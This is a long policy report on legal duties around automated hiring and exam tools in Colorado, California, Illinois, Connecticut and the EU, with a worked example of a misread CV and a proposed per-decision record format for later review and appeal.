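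Applicants a university rejects have no FERPA rights there, because the law protects only people who have attended. Students who do have FERPA rights have little power to enforce them. They can complain to the Department of Education, but the Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that individuals cannot sue over FERPA's confidentiality rules, and lower courts have applied that reasoning to other parts of the act.

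### How Colorado came to its 2026 act

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required deployers to assess high-risk systems for discrimination every year. The legislature replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) describes a wider move away from compulsory bias audits and toward disclosure, though New York City still requires audits for some hiring tools. This change makes outside inspection harder, because a notice goes to one person, who cannot see how the tool treated anyone else.

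The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the full text of the state's law, uses the term "developer" for the vendor and "consumer" for the person affected, including employees and job applicants. It also covers people outside Colorado if a business in the state is evaluating them for an opportunity there.

The act required the attorney general to write detailed rules by 1 January 2027. His office, the Colorado Department of Law, published a draft on 11 August 2026 and an interim draft on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), published in a newsletter for recruiters on 3 December, reported that the department had adopted the rules on 19 November but that they were not yet final. A deployer should work from the November text, because the rule numbers and some deadlines changed between drafts.

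### When a tool "materially influences" a decision

The act applies to tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as one about access to a job or an education opportunity. The tool's output must be more than a minor factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The act does not cover incidental or clerical uses, such as a recruiter asking a chatbot only to summarise a CV, but it probably does cover asking the chatbot to rank the applicants.

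The act's coverage of education is less clear. It excludes classroom personalisation, and it excludes routine academic administration unless that materially influences a consequential decision. It therefore probably doesn't cover a software mark on one homework essay, but it does cover a score that decides admission or a scholarship. Vendors of exam-monitoring software may claim the exemption for fraud prevention. That argument looks weak because the exemption mostly describes identity checks and controls required by other laws, but no court has tested it.

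Most disputes will concern tools whose output a human sees before deciding. The August draft offered the public two tests for material influence, according to *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. The interim draft adopted the second, presuming influence if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision was consistent with it. A deployer could rebut the presumption with contemporaneous evidence of, for example, an independent review of other substantial information or a cut-off that it applied consistently.

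In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that the test confused correlation with causation. The presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion as the tool, which would happen more often with better tools. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) had already complained in July that the statute's threshold was much lower than California's.

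The Chamber is right that agreement does not prove influence, but only the deployer can know what its reviewer read and how long she took, so it makes sense to ask the deployer for the evidence. The adopted rules went further. As Staney quotes them, they presume influence whenever the tool produces a score, rank or similar output about a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. Agreement no longer seems to matter for the presumption, but evidence that the employer departed from the tool's output helps to rebut it.

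One example in the adopted rules is a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their scores. The presumption applies to her, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her own review. She cannot rebut it if she simply hires the top name on the list. The recruiter who rejected everyone under 65 with one click would be in the same position. She would need to show that she had the time, authority and expertise to judge the applicants independently, and that she did so.

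If an employer rebuts the presumption, the act does not cover its tool, and the employer does not have to give the applicant any of the disclosures below. Good records of human review can therefore reduce what an employer has to tell applicants, even though those records would have been useful to them.

### Three years of records

For at least three years after the decision, a deployer must keep the records reasonably necessary to show that it complied with the act. These may include version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of changes made to reduce a problem. The act does not expressly list the applicant's input or score.

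Vendors must keep version identifiers, changelogs and the update notices they sent to deployers. They must also give deployers a description of the tool's intended uses, limitations and training data, with instructions for monitoring and human review. If an update is likely to have a material effect on the output, the vendor must notify deployers within a reasonable time. If the update that lowered the applicant's score from 67 to 64 was material, his employer should have received a notice.

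A vendor must keep a record for three years after creating it, while a deployer must keep its records for three years after the decision. If a vendor writes a changelog in January 2027 and an employer is still using that version in December 2029, the vendor may delete the changelog in January 2030, but the employer may need it until December 2032. A deployer should therefore save its own copy of every notice and changelog when it arrives.

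### What a rejected person must receive

Before using a covered tool, a deployer must give clear notice, which can be a prominent public notice near the point where people apply. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the deployer must send the person a letter describing the decision and the tool's role in it in plain language. The letter must also explain the rights to correction and human review, and how to request the tool's name, version and vendor and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used.

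The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* added a requirement that the letter state the principal reasons specifically. Citing "internal standards or policies" would not be enough. If the decision rested on an inference, such as a guess about someone's socioeconomic status from their address and work history, the letter would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. If it rested on a score, the letter would have to give the score and explain what data produced it. The letter would also have to include any factor that caused an automatic denial.

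Under that draft, the applicant with the misread CV would have learned that he scored 64 and that his experience counted against him, but he might not have learned that the tool had counted two years. The draft accepted "credit score and length of employment" as a sufficiently specific reason, which gives the kinds of data but not their values. To see the figure, he would have had to request his personal data, which the draft defined to include every input about him as well as the final score.

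Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, addressed this problem in a comment on the rules, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. Thornhill asked for reasons specific to the decision, so that a person can identify possible errors and raise a material objection. The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay also called for stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the October hearing.

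The interim draft still treated scores and inferences as personal data that a deployer must produce on request, and business groups wanted less disclosure. Crenshaw objected that scores often come from proprietary models and that disclosing the scores could help people reverse-engineer the models or commit fraud. The Chamber proposed disclosing only the categories of data behind a score. The applicant would then learn only that the tool used his "employment history", which he could have guessed. The Houston teachers had their scores and still could not check them, so the inputs are probably more useful to a challenger than the score.

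The Chamber had a stronger case on data sources. The drafts required deployers to name each source, including the original source of any data a broker collected from someone else. The interim draft also presumed that a deployer knew which sources its vendor used, and gave the deployer 15 days to list every third party holding relevant data that the deployer did not hold. A small employer that rents a scoring tool may have no way to identify these sources. It can reduce the problem by requiring the vendor, in their contract, to supply the list.

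Under another provision of the draft, a deployer would comply only if it could explain how the tool influenced the decision and accurately give the principal reasons. The statute does not require a deployer to store each input and output, but it is hard to see how one could meet this standard without doing so.

Colorado's act lets deployers withhold trade secrets if they tell the person that they have withheld something. The deployer makes the first judgement about what counts as a trade secret, and the applicant cannot sue under the act to have that judgement reviewed. In the EU, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an authority or a court weighs trade secret claims.

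### Correcting facts and reviewing the decision

A person who suffers an adverse outcome can correct inaccurate personal data that the tool used, but this right does not extend to "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". For example, a job applicant can correct a record of two years' experience to six, but cannot demand that the employer change a score of 64 to 79.

The August draft let someone who corrected their data ask for reconsideration, which meant repeating the decision process with the correct data to produce a new score. But the draft did not specify which version of the tool to use. If the vendor has updated the tool since the original decision, the new score reflects both the correction and the update, and nobody can separate their effects unless the deployer can still run the old version.

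The act also gives the person an opportunity for "meaningful human review". The appeal reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and the definition has four further parts:

- She considers the relevant primary evidence that is available, which for a job applicant would include the CV itself.
- She has training in conducting the review.
- She does not default to the system's output.
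- She has enough information to understand the tool's intended use, its limitations, its categories of inputs and the principal factors behind the output.

The August draft called for a reviewer who, whenever feasible, had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. It prohibited automated tools from assisting in the review, and Staney reports that the adopted rules kept this ban. The draft also required the deployer to record the reviewer's identity, authority and training; the times of the review; the evidence and information about the tool that she had available; the result; and her written justification. Under the adopted rules, the deployer must confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. Crenshaw thought the interim version was more prescriptive than the statute allowed.

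The right is significantly limited because a deployer owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act does not define the phrase. The August draft listed factors such as the harm to the person, whether the outcome was reversible, the cost of the review and the deployer's size, and put the burden of proof on the deployer. It presumed that a review was reasonable where the outcome was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. Its examples concern housing, and one rejected job application probably would not qualify.

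Another example in the draft shows how narrow a review could be. A shop refuses a customer a credit card because her credit score is below the threshold. The reviewer checks that the tool worked as intended and confirms the refusal without looking at the underlying evidence. If an employer reviewed the misread CV the same way, the result would depend on what the reviewer treated as the tool, because the scoring software worked as intended but the text it received contained the error.

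### The route for schools

Schools subject to FERPA can send the Colorado notices through their existing FERPA channels. They can also handle corrections and reconsideration through their existing record and appeal procedures if these offer a reasonable way to request both. The August draft's rules on the content of the letter also applied to schools. A university reducing a scholarship, for example, would have to say that it used an automated system and give the principal reasons.

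This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the two laws do not match well. A FERPA hearing can settle whether a record is accurate, while Colorado's act also provides for reconsideration of the decision. Another subsection excuses a school from creating a separate review process if it has one "to comply with FERPA", which a school could read as permission to offer nothing more. A rejected university applicant is in an even weaker position, because the act refers to requests by a parent, guardian or "eligible student" and the applicant is not yet a student there. Universities would be safer giving rejected applicants the ordinary Colorado process.

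### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

Only the attorney general can enforce the act's duties on notices, records and review. A breach is a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection law. Until 2030, the attorney general must give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. A rejected applicant cannot sue for a missing notice but keeps any existing rights under discrimination law. In a discrimination case under state law, courts divide responsibility between the vendor and the deployer according to each one's fault, and a contract generally cannot make one pay for the other's discrimination. Both therefore have a reason to keep their own evidence of who chose which setting.

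Business groups asked for more time to comply. The revised draft came two weeks after the date given in the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, and the duties were due to begin less than three months after the draft. According to Crenshaw, the department responded with a cover letter promising to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber pointed out that this promise was not binding and asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that banking and technology groups made similar requests at the hearing and warned of conflicts with existing laws.

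Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law in April 2026, and the lawsuit has also led to the suspension of enforcement of the law that replaced it (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Staney reported on 3 December that the suspension lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. It stops the attorney general from enforcing the replacement law, but does not repeal that law or change its start date. A deployer that waits for the ruling before keeping records may be unable to reconstruct its decisions from the months before.

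### California

California regulates hiring tools through its civil-rights rules and automated decisions more broadly through its privacy rules. The civil-rights rules, in force since 1 October 2025, apply to employers with five or more employees. These employers must keep applications, selection criteria and "automated-decision system data" for four years after the record is made or the decision is taken, whichever is later. This data includes anything the tool uses or produces, and any data used to customise it for that employer. An applicant's extracted text and score would both count.

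This is the clearest record-keeping duty for hiring tools among the American rules described here. It lasts longer than the three years applicants normally have to file a complaint with the state's Civil Rights Department. The rules also make evidence of testing for bias, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to keep their test results. But the rules do not entitle a rejected applicant to a copy of the data.

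The privacy rules come closer to that. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring and education, must tell people beforehand and explain on request how the technology processed their data and how the business used the output. Businesses generally have 45 days to answer and can extend that by another 45. People can also opt out, with some exceptions. One exception covers hiring and admissions tools that only assess someone's ability to do the work or the course, provided the tool works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate.

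*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) contrasts the thresholds in California and Colorado. California's privacy law applies only to for-profit businesses above certain sizes, so it does not cover public schools. Its rules on automated decisions also apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. It does not do so if a human knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. The recruiter clearing 200 names meets at most part of that test, so her employer would probably be covered in both states. The hiring manager who interviews every candidate would be outside California's rules, but to be outside Colorado's she would have to rebut a presumption.

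### Illinois and Connecticut

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois law has required employers to notify people when they use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion or dismissal, among other decisions. The law prohibits uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect and the use of postcodes as a substitute for a protected characteristic such as race. It does not give people a right to know why they were rejected, or set a period for keeping the tool's records. A person in Illinois has two years to file a discrimination charge with the state, so a private employer that keeps its records for only the one year required by federal law may have deleted them before it receives the charge.

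An older Illinois law on video interviews can make it harder to keep an audit trail. Employers that use AI to analyse recorded interviews must first explain how the AI works and get the applicant's consent. If the applicant asks, the employer must delete the video and all copies within 30 days, but the federal rule requires employers to keep hiring records for a year. An employer could try to delete the video and keep the score and analysis, but then nobody could rerun the evaluation. Employers should take legal advice before deleting anything that might be relevant to a charge.

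Connecticut's 2026 act, Senate Bill 5, has requirements for giving reasons similar to those in Colorado's act. According to *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026), which described the bill in May, a deployer that makes an adverse employment decision must give a high-level statement of the principal reasons, how far the automated output contributed, and the type and source of the data. The person can examine and correct data they did not supply. That limit could matter for the misread CV, because the applicant supplied the PDF. An employer might argue that he therefore supplied the "two years" too, although the employer's own software made the error.

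The act takes effect in stages. Mills reports that the first obligations began on 1 October 2026 and include a duty to disclose in certain official layoff notices whether AI played a part. Employers can check the enacted text for the start date for hiring tools.

### Duties and dates

| Duty | Who bears it | Content | Period | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping hiring records (29 CFR 1602.14) | Private employers with 15 or more employees | Applications and other hiring records made or kept | One year from the record or decision, whichever is later; until the case ends if someone files a charge | Already applies |
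| Keeping hiring records (29 CFR Part 1602) | State and local governments, school districts, universities | As above | Two years | Already applies |
| Impact records (Uniform Guidelines) | Employers under Title VII | Effects by sex, race and ethnic group; evidence of validity if there is adverse impact | Larger employers check at least yearly | Since 1978; check current status |
| Inspection (FERPA) | Schools and universities with federal education funding | Access to education records | 45 days from the request | Already applies |
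| Amendment and hearing (FERPA) | As above | Correction of inaccurate or misleading records, not of the judgement behind a grade | Reasonable time | Already applies |
| Keeping records (Colorado) | Vendor | Versions, changelogs, documentation and update notices | Three years from creation of the record | 1 January 2027 |
| Keeping records (Colorado) | Deployer | Whatever is reasonably necessary to show compliance | Three years from the decision | 1 January 2027 |
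| Disclosure after an adverse outcome (Colorado) | Deployer | The decision, the tool's role, how to get more information, and the person's rights | 30 days from the decision | 1 January 2027; enforcement on hold |
| Human review (Colorado) | Deployer, where commercially reasonable | Review by a trained person able to override the decision | Confirm in 10 days, finish in 45, under the adopted rules | 1 January 2027; enforcement on hold |
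| Keeping hiring records (California civil-rights rules) | Employers with five or more employees | Applications, selection criteria and the tool's data | Four years from the record or decision, whichever is later | 1 October 2025 |
| Notice, opt-out and access (California privacy rules) | Larger for-profit businesses | Use of the technology and how it processed the person's data | 45 days for access, extendable by 45 | 1 January 2027 |
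| Notice of AI use (Illinois) | Employers | That the employer uses AI in employment decisions | No period for keeping the tool's records | 1 January 2026 |
| Deleting video interviews (Illinois) | Employers using AI to analyse them | The video and all copies | 30 days from the applicant's request | 1 January 2020 |
| Reasons and correction (Connecticut) | Deployers making employment decisions | Principal reasons, the tool's contribution, type and source of data | After an adverse decision | In stages; first duties of the act began 1 October 2026 |

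## Deciding what to record for each decision

None of the laws described so far contains a complete list of what to record about one automated decision. Even California's hiring rules do not spell out what to keep about the recruiter's part or the rejection letter. Deployers therefore have to write their own list. The best place to start is with the questions people ask after a rejection, a failed exam or an accusation of cheating:

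- Did you use software on me?
- What information about me did it work from?
- Which version ran, and with what rules and settings?
- What did it produce, and what result did I need?
- Who made the decision?
- What did you tell me, and when?

An appeal reviewer will also want to know whether anyone has corrected anything since.

### The field list

| Group | For a job application | For an essay or exam |
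|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and times | Decision number; applicant reference; vacancy; whether a tool was used and which one; times of receipt, scoring, decision and notice | Candidate number; paper and question; the same times |
| Original and extracted input | The uploaded file; the text and facts the software took from it; answers typed into forms; data from elsewhere, with its source | The scan or typed file; the recognised text; for a cheating flag, the clip or data that set it off |
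| Version and settings | Version of the extraction software and of the scoring tool; deployment identifier (explained below) | The same, plus the version of the marking scheme |
| Output and threshold | Unrounded score and its parts; threshold; rank and who else was in the pool; warnings | Mark for each criterion; grade boundary; level at which the tool raises a flag |
| Human action | Who acted, when, on what information, with what result and reason | The examiner's or invigilator's own judgement |
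| Notice | Exact text, time and address; reasons given; how to object and by when | Results slip or letter of allegation |
| Later corrections | What changed, when, on whose request and evidence; any new output | Re-marks and amended grades |

The decision number links the other groups. It should not contain a name or email address, so that staff can quote it and the vendor can log it without identifying the applicant. The record needs exact times because a vendor may update a tool at midday, and the date alone would then leave two possible versions for every application scored that day. Without this group, a deployer may be unable to find the case or tell the applicant whether it used software.

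As with the two-column CV, finding a misreading requires both the original document and the input the tool extracted from it. If the deployer keeps only the extracted facts, the file looks consistent because little experience led to a low score and a rejection. Keeping only the original leaves no record of what the tool worked from. Data from elsewhere, such as a broker's profile, also needs its source recorded, because the applicant never saw the data and has to know whom to ask for a correction.

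Nobody can attempt to replay a decision without the version and settings. The record needs a separate version number for the extraction software because it may come from a different vendor. Tools built on language models need additional fields, which the next section covers.

The record should contain the score the tool calculated, not the rounded one it displayed. If a score of 64.6 appears on screen as 65, an applicant who learns that she scored 65 against a threshold of 65 will reasonably think the rejection was a mistake. The record should also include the threshold applied, because recruiters can change it halfway through a vacancy. For a ranking, it should also list the other candidates in the pool.

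If the record omits the human action, a deployer in the EU cannot show that the decision was not solely automated, and one in Colorado cannot rebut the presumption that the tool influenced it. A later section covers what to record about the human action. The record also needs the full text of the notice, because organisations edit their templates. If it shows only "rejection letter 3", the two sides may dispute what that letter said when it was sent.

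Corrections need separate entries. If a recruiter overwrites "2 years" of experience with "7 years", the file will show seven years and a score calculated from two, with no evidence of the mistake. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, solves this by sealing each record when the system makes the decision. Anything learned afterwards goes into a new record that cites the original decision number.

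### One identifier across vendor and deployer

These seven groups make up the decision record. The vendor's changes between versions, its tests of the tool and the reason for setting the threshold at 65 are the same for every applicant the tool scored, so they should be stored once, in the system record. Copying them into every decision record would waste space, and the copies could become inconsistent. Each decision record needs only a reliable pointer to them.

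Ojewale and colleagues attach a stable deployment identifier to every event that concerns a particular deployment. For hiring and exams it helps to define this identifier strictly, as one label for one exact combination of extraction version, scoring version, settings and threshold at one deployer. If either side changes any of these, the label changes too. Here is what the two organisations might hold under the label DEP-31:

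| Holder | Entry filed under DEP-31 |
|---|---|
| Employer, decision record | Decision D-58213: score 61, threshold 65, rejected |
| Employer, system record | Threshold of 65 for shift managers; approved by the head of recruitment on 1 February 2027, with her reason |
| Vendor, system record | Extraction software 2.8 and scoring tool 5.3; release date, list of changes, test results |

An investigator can use the label on a rejection to find the record of the threshold's approval and the vendor's list of changes. The label can also be used to find other people affected by an error. If the vendor discovers in April that extraction software 2.8 misreads certain dates, it can tell each customer which labels include that version, and the customers can find every affected applicant, including those who never complained.

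This works only if the vendor returns the label with every score. If the vendor updates its tool without changing the label, the link breaks without anyone noticing, so the contract should forbid this. The deployer can also set its own software to hold back any score whose label is not in its records.

Vendors may not want customers looking through their logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a vendor publish a signed reference to an entry in its log, with the version number and a *hash* of the model file (a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file changes), and keep the rest private. An inspector could then confirm that the vendor's entry exists and matches the employer's. Such a reference would not have been enough for the Houston teachers, because knowing which version produced a score does not let anyone recalculate it.

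### Successful candidates and cases without the tool

Successful candidates seldom complain, but a deployer needs their records to check for disparities in selection rates. Suppose its tool rejects 60 applicants from one group and 80 from another. If 100 people applied from each group, the selection rates are 40% and 20%, a serious disparity. If 100 applied from the first group and 400 from the second, the rates are 40% and 80%, and the disparity runs the other way. A log of rejections alone would look the same in both cases. A rejected applicant's lawyer will also want to see whether someone with the same experience was selected.

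Some decisions are made without the tool because the service was down, the applicant opted out, or an examiner preferred to mark by hand. Each of these still needs a decision record, with "tool used: no" and the reason. Otherwise a missing record could mean that the tool did not run or that someone lost or deleted the evidence, and the deployer cannot answer the first question on the list with confidence.

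The European draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, supports this practice. *AI trustworthiness framework*, which the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published for comment in May 2026, defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur, so an expected score that never arrives is an event to log. These cases also allow a rough comparison between outcomes with and without the tool, though applicants who opt out may differ from those who do not.

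### A misread CV, recorded in full

The following case is invented and separate from the earlier one. An applicant seeks a post as a shift manager, which asks for five years' relevant experience. Her CV lists two jobs, one as a team leader from March 2020 to March 2022 and one as a shift supervisor from "March 2022 to date". When she applies in March 2027 she has seven years' experience. The extraction software does not recognise "to date" as an end date and counts the second job as zero months. The employer's decision record looks like this:

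| Group | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and times | Decision number | D-58213 |
| | Applicant; vacancy | A-20817; V-0442, shift manager |
| | Tool used | Yes |
| | Received; scored (UTC) | 8 March 2027, 09:14:05; 09:14:22 |
| | Decided; notice sent (UTC) | 9 March 2027, 10:41:10; 17:00:03 |
| Original input | File | CV as uploaded, PDF, 38 KB, with its hash |
| | Employment section of the file | "Team leader, March 2020 to March 2022. Shift supervisor, March 2022 to date." |
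| Extracted input | Job 1 | Team leader; start 2020-03; end 2022-03; 24 months |
| | Job 2 | Shift supervisor; start 2022-03; end blank; 0 months |
| | Relevant experience | 2 years |
| Version and settings | Deployment identifier | DEP-31 (extraction 2.8, scoring 5.3) |
| Output and threshold | Part-scores | Experience 16 of 40; skills 27 of 35; qualifications 18 of 25 |
| | Score; threshold | 61.0; 65 |
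| | Result | Below threshold, recommended for rejection |
| Human action | Reviewer; action | R-12; confirmed 46 rejections together |
| | CV opened | No |
| | Reason entered | None |
| Notice | Text | "Other candidates matched the role more closely." |
| | Sent to; how to object | Applicant's email address; not stated |
| Later corrections | | None by 9 March 2027 |

A reader who compares the original input with the extracted input can find the error in a minute. The extracted entry for the second job has a start date, no end date and zero months, but the CV shows that the applicant still holds the job. Under the scoring rule in the system record for DEP-31, each year of relevant experience earns eight points, up to 40. She received 16 points for two years. Seven years would have earned her 40 points and raised her total to 85.

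Few real tools work by simple addition, so an employer would normally have to rerun version 5.3 on the corrected input. A later section covers how she could use this record in an appeal.

The record also shows failings in the employer's process. The recruiter confirmed 46 rejections at once without opening this CV, and the letter gave the applicant no usable reason or way to object. Employers need the same entries to defend themselves in cases where a recruiter did read the CV, even if they might prefer not to have such failings in writing.

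### The same case in a thin log

Many systems keep much less. A typical log of the same rejection might consist of two lines:

```
2027-03-08T09:14:22Z candidate=A-20817 vacancy=V-0442 event=SCORED score=61 status=OK
2027-03-09T10:41:10Z candidate=A-20817 vacancy=V-0442 event=STAGE_CHANGE stage=REJECTED
```

From these lines the employer can tell the applicant that it used a tool, when it did so and what she scored. The entry "status=OK" is even correct, since the software ran without a technical fault. Nobody could answer the following questions from this log:

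- What did the software take from her CV, and how much experience did it count?
- Which versions ran, with which settings?
- What score did she need?
- Did a person make or check the decision, and what did that person see?
- What did the employer tell her, and did it explain how to object?
- Has anyone corrected anything since?

The employer may still have the PDF, because hiring rules often require it to keep applications. Suppose the vendor fixes the extraction software in April and the employer runs the PDF again in May. The software now counts seven years and the score is 85. The employer has two scores for the applicant it rejected and no evidence of why they differ. If it kept only the new result, it might tell her that the tool reads her CV correctly.

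### What the full record costs to store

The full record takes about 50 KB, of which the PDF accounts for 38 KB and everything else for 12 KB. Solozobov estimates 5 to 20 KB for a complete structured record without the original files, so 12 KB is realistic. For an employer with 200,000 applications a year, the sum is:

200,000 × 50 KB = 10,000,000 KB, or about 10 GB a year

Keeping four years of records, as California requires, would take about 40 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The thin log would take about 160 MB over the same period, but the saving is too small to matter.

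Writing full records is also fast enough. Solozobov's lowest estimate is that a single worker process can write about three full records per second in a form that reveals later changes. At that rate, a year's 200,000 applications would take less than 19 hours. He derived the estimate from other people's published benchmarks and has not yet measured the rate on his own design.

Exam records can take up far more space. For 200,000 candidates, scanned scripts at 2 MB each would take 400 GB, and an hour of video per candidate, at 500 MB an hour, would take 100 TB. For video, storage costs become a good reason to keep less.

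### Three published designs

Ojewale and colleagues' design fits the system record best. It gives every event a number, a time, the system and person responsible, an event type, and identifiers for the model, the data and the deployment. Approvals and waivers also have an owner, a reason and a scope, which would cover the recruitment head's choice of 65. An industry could add its own rules, such as requiring an approval on file before any version goes live.

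The core fields include neither the affected person nor the decision about them. When someone uses the model, the sample software logs hashes of the request and the response, the time taken and an optional short preview. For the misread CV, that record would be little better than the thin log. The software is a small proof of concept. It also records training, deployment and approval events and can detect whether anyone has altered the log, but its designers have not tried it with auditors or affected people. The two case studies, a bank's chatbot and an assistant that drafts doctors' notes, are hypothetical.

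Solozobov's design covers single decisions. It lists the inputs, each with a source and a version, so a record can include both the PDF and the extracted text. It also has room for decisions made by upstream systems, which would suit extraction software from a separate vendor. But only ten fields are required at every level of detail, including the decision number, the type of decision, the output, the time and whether a human overrode the result. The input, the tool's version, the threshold and the notice are not among the ten, so a log only slightly more detailed than the thin log could satisfy the design.

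Solozobov allows such short records because some systems make thousands of decisions per second, but he recommends at least the middle level of detail for high-risk AI. An employer with 200,000 applications a year makes far fewer decisions and can keep the full version for every applicant. It would have to add fields for the notice. It would also have to record human confirmations, because the compulsory entry only shows whether someone overrode the tool. If nobody did, a recruiter may have read the CV and agreed, or nobody may have looked at it.

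Brandes starts from uses, as this section does. He asks whether a reader who has only the record and the items it cites could explain the decision, tell how far to rely on it, repeat it and challenge it. From these uses he derives ten questions. Most match the groups above, but three add something:

- What does the decision *not* establish? A score of 61 for one vacancy does not make someone unsuitable for the next, and a record that states this makes it harder for an employer to reuse the score.
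- Can anyone repeat the decision, and which parts, such as a reviewer's judgement, are not repeatable?
- Where can the person take a challenge, and on what grounds?

Brandes also tested 164 copies of three invented records, each copy with one defect. Software that checked only whether a record had the required structure rejected 51 copies, all of them missing a whole section. It accepted every copy with an emptied answer, a missing specialist field or a contradiction between fields. It also accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty.

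He then added checks for specialist fields, blank answers and contradictions. Together the four checks caught all 164 defects, but he designed both the defects and the checks, so this shows only that the checks work as written.

Five sample records that came with Brandes's own format passed every check, yet all five contained the same generic text about how to object, whether the case was a dispute over a label or a piece of software. One of the real platform statements he examined had "VIDE", French for "empty", in a compulsory field. He notes that requiring a field doesn't ensure a useful answer. A deployer should have someone outside the team read a sample of records and try to answer the six questions from them.

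Two more of his invented records show the limits of automatic checking. In one, he changed a split vote to a unanimous one, and the record passed every check because it was internally consistent. Only a second record kept by someone else could expose the change, which is a reason for the vendor to keep its own copy of each score under the same decision number.

In the other, a system applied a rule wrongly but recorded its evidence accurately. No general check caught the error, but a reader who applied the rule to the evidence would. The misread CV is an example, and an employer could write a check for it that flags every record where a job has a start date and zero months.

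### The two logging standards

Two draft standards may determine what vendors log by default. ISO/IEC 24970 is international and covers logging for AI systems in general. The European prEN 18229-1 relies on it and ties it to Article 12 of the AI Act. Vendors have a commercial incentive to follow a European standard once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal, because the law then presumes that they meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers.

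When the standards specialist Smith (2026) described the two standards in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had just opened for public comment. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, cites a 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 24970 but still lists the European version as a final draft. CEN has scheduled both European standards for publication in mid-2027, about six months before Article 12 starts to apply.

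The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 that went to a vote in November 2025 (CEN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025) describes a log entry as containing a time, source, event type, content and sometimes a severity label. It lists "user redress" as a possible purpose of logging, which Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not. But the draft has no fixed set of fields, and vendors choose which events to log according to risk.

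*EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, summarises the draft's section on what to log. Most of that section covers error codes, error severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. The misread CV caused no error, and a vendor could log the request and its result, as the draft also envisages, without logging the experience extracted from the CV. The draft does help deployers by requiring the vendor to explain and justify in its documentation how it chose the events to log. A deployer can ask for that explanation before buying.

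prEN 18229-1 is less helpful to the person affected. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning so that an authority or the vendor can verify that it worked as intended. Rejected applicants and their appeal reviewers are not mentioned. They might still benefit indirectly, because the draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm and links the level of traceability to the harms a vendor identifies. A vendor that lists wrongful rejection as a harm would have to consider what logs are needed to analyse it.

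CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for the AI Act standards. If the public enquiry has a positive outcome, the two bodies can skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version. If they use this procedure for prEN 18229-1, the first edition could keep the narrow definition even if commenters asked for a wider one. A deployer that wants the fields listed in this section should therefore attach the list to its contract rather than rely on a promise to follow the standards.

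| Design | Best suited to | What is missing for the misread CV | Status and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues | System record | The applicant, the extracted input and the decision about her | Working sample software; no trial with users |
| Solozobov | Decision record | Notice; threshold value; human confirmation without an override | Published design; speed and size estimated, not measured |
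| Brandes | Checking whether a decision record is good enough | Specific fields for CVs and essays | 164 seeded defects and 25 real statements; no trial with readers |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Vendor's technical log | Any fixed requirement to keep extracted facts | Final draft by June 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Vendor's compliance with Article 12 | Applicants and appeal reviewers as users of the log | Public enquiry opened in May 2026 |

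### More fields, more noise and more personal data

Recording many details about each decision can bury the useful facts and create a store of sensitive information. The ISO/IEC draft warns that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. Ojewale and colleagues point out that a system in continuous use can generate millions of records. They want logs to hold as little personal content as possible and to favour metadata over raw text. The GDPR's data minimisation principle also limits organisations to the personal data they need for their purpose.

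The complaint about noise is fair for technical logs, where memory use and response times can bury the few lines that matter, but it is much weaker for one structured record per decision. Brandes offers a useful test, which is to remove an item and ask whether a reader can still explain, repeat and challenge the decision. By this test the extracted experience is clearly needed, but the applicant's browser, her location when she applied and the scoring time in milliseconds are not, so a deployer should leave them out.

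Privacy is the more serious concern. A file of 200,000 CVs with scores attached would be valuable to a thief and embarrassing to the people in it. But the employer already holds the CVs, and often must keep them. The full record adds the extracted facts, the score, the letter and the reviewer's actions. Recording those actions burdens staff, and Ojewale and colleagues caution that logs must not become an excuse for monitoring workers.

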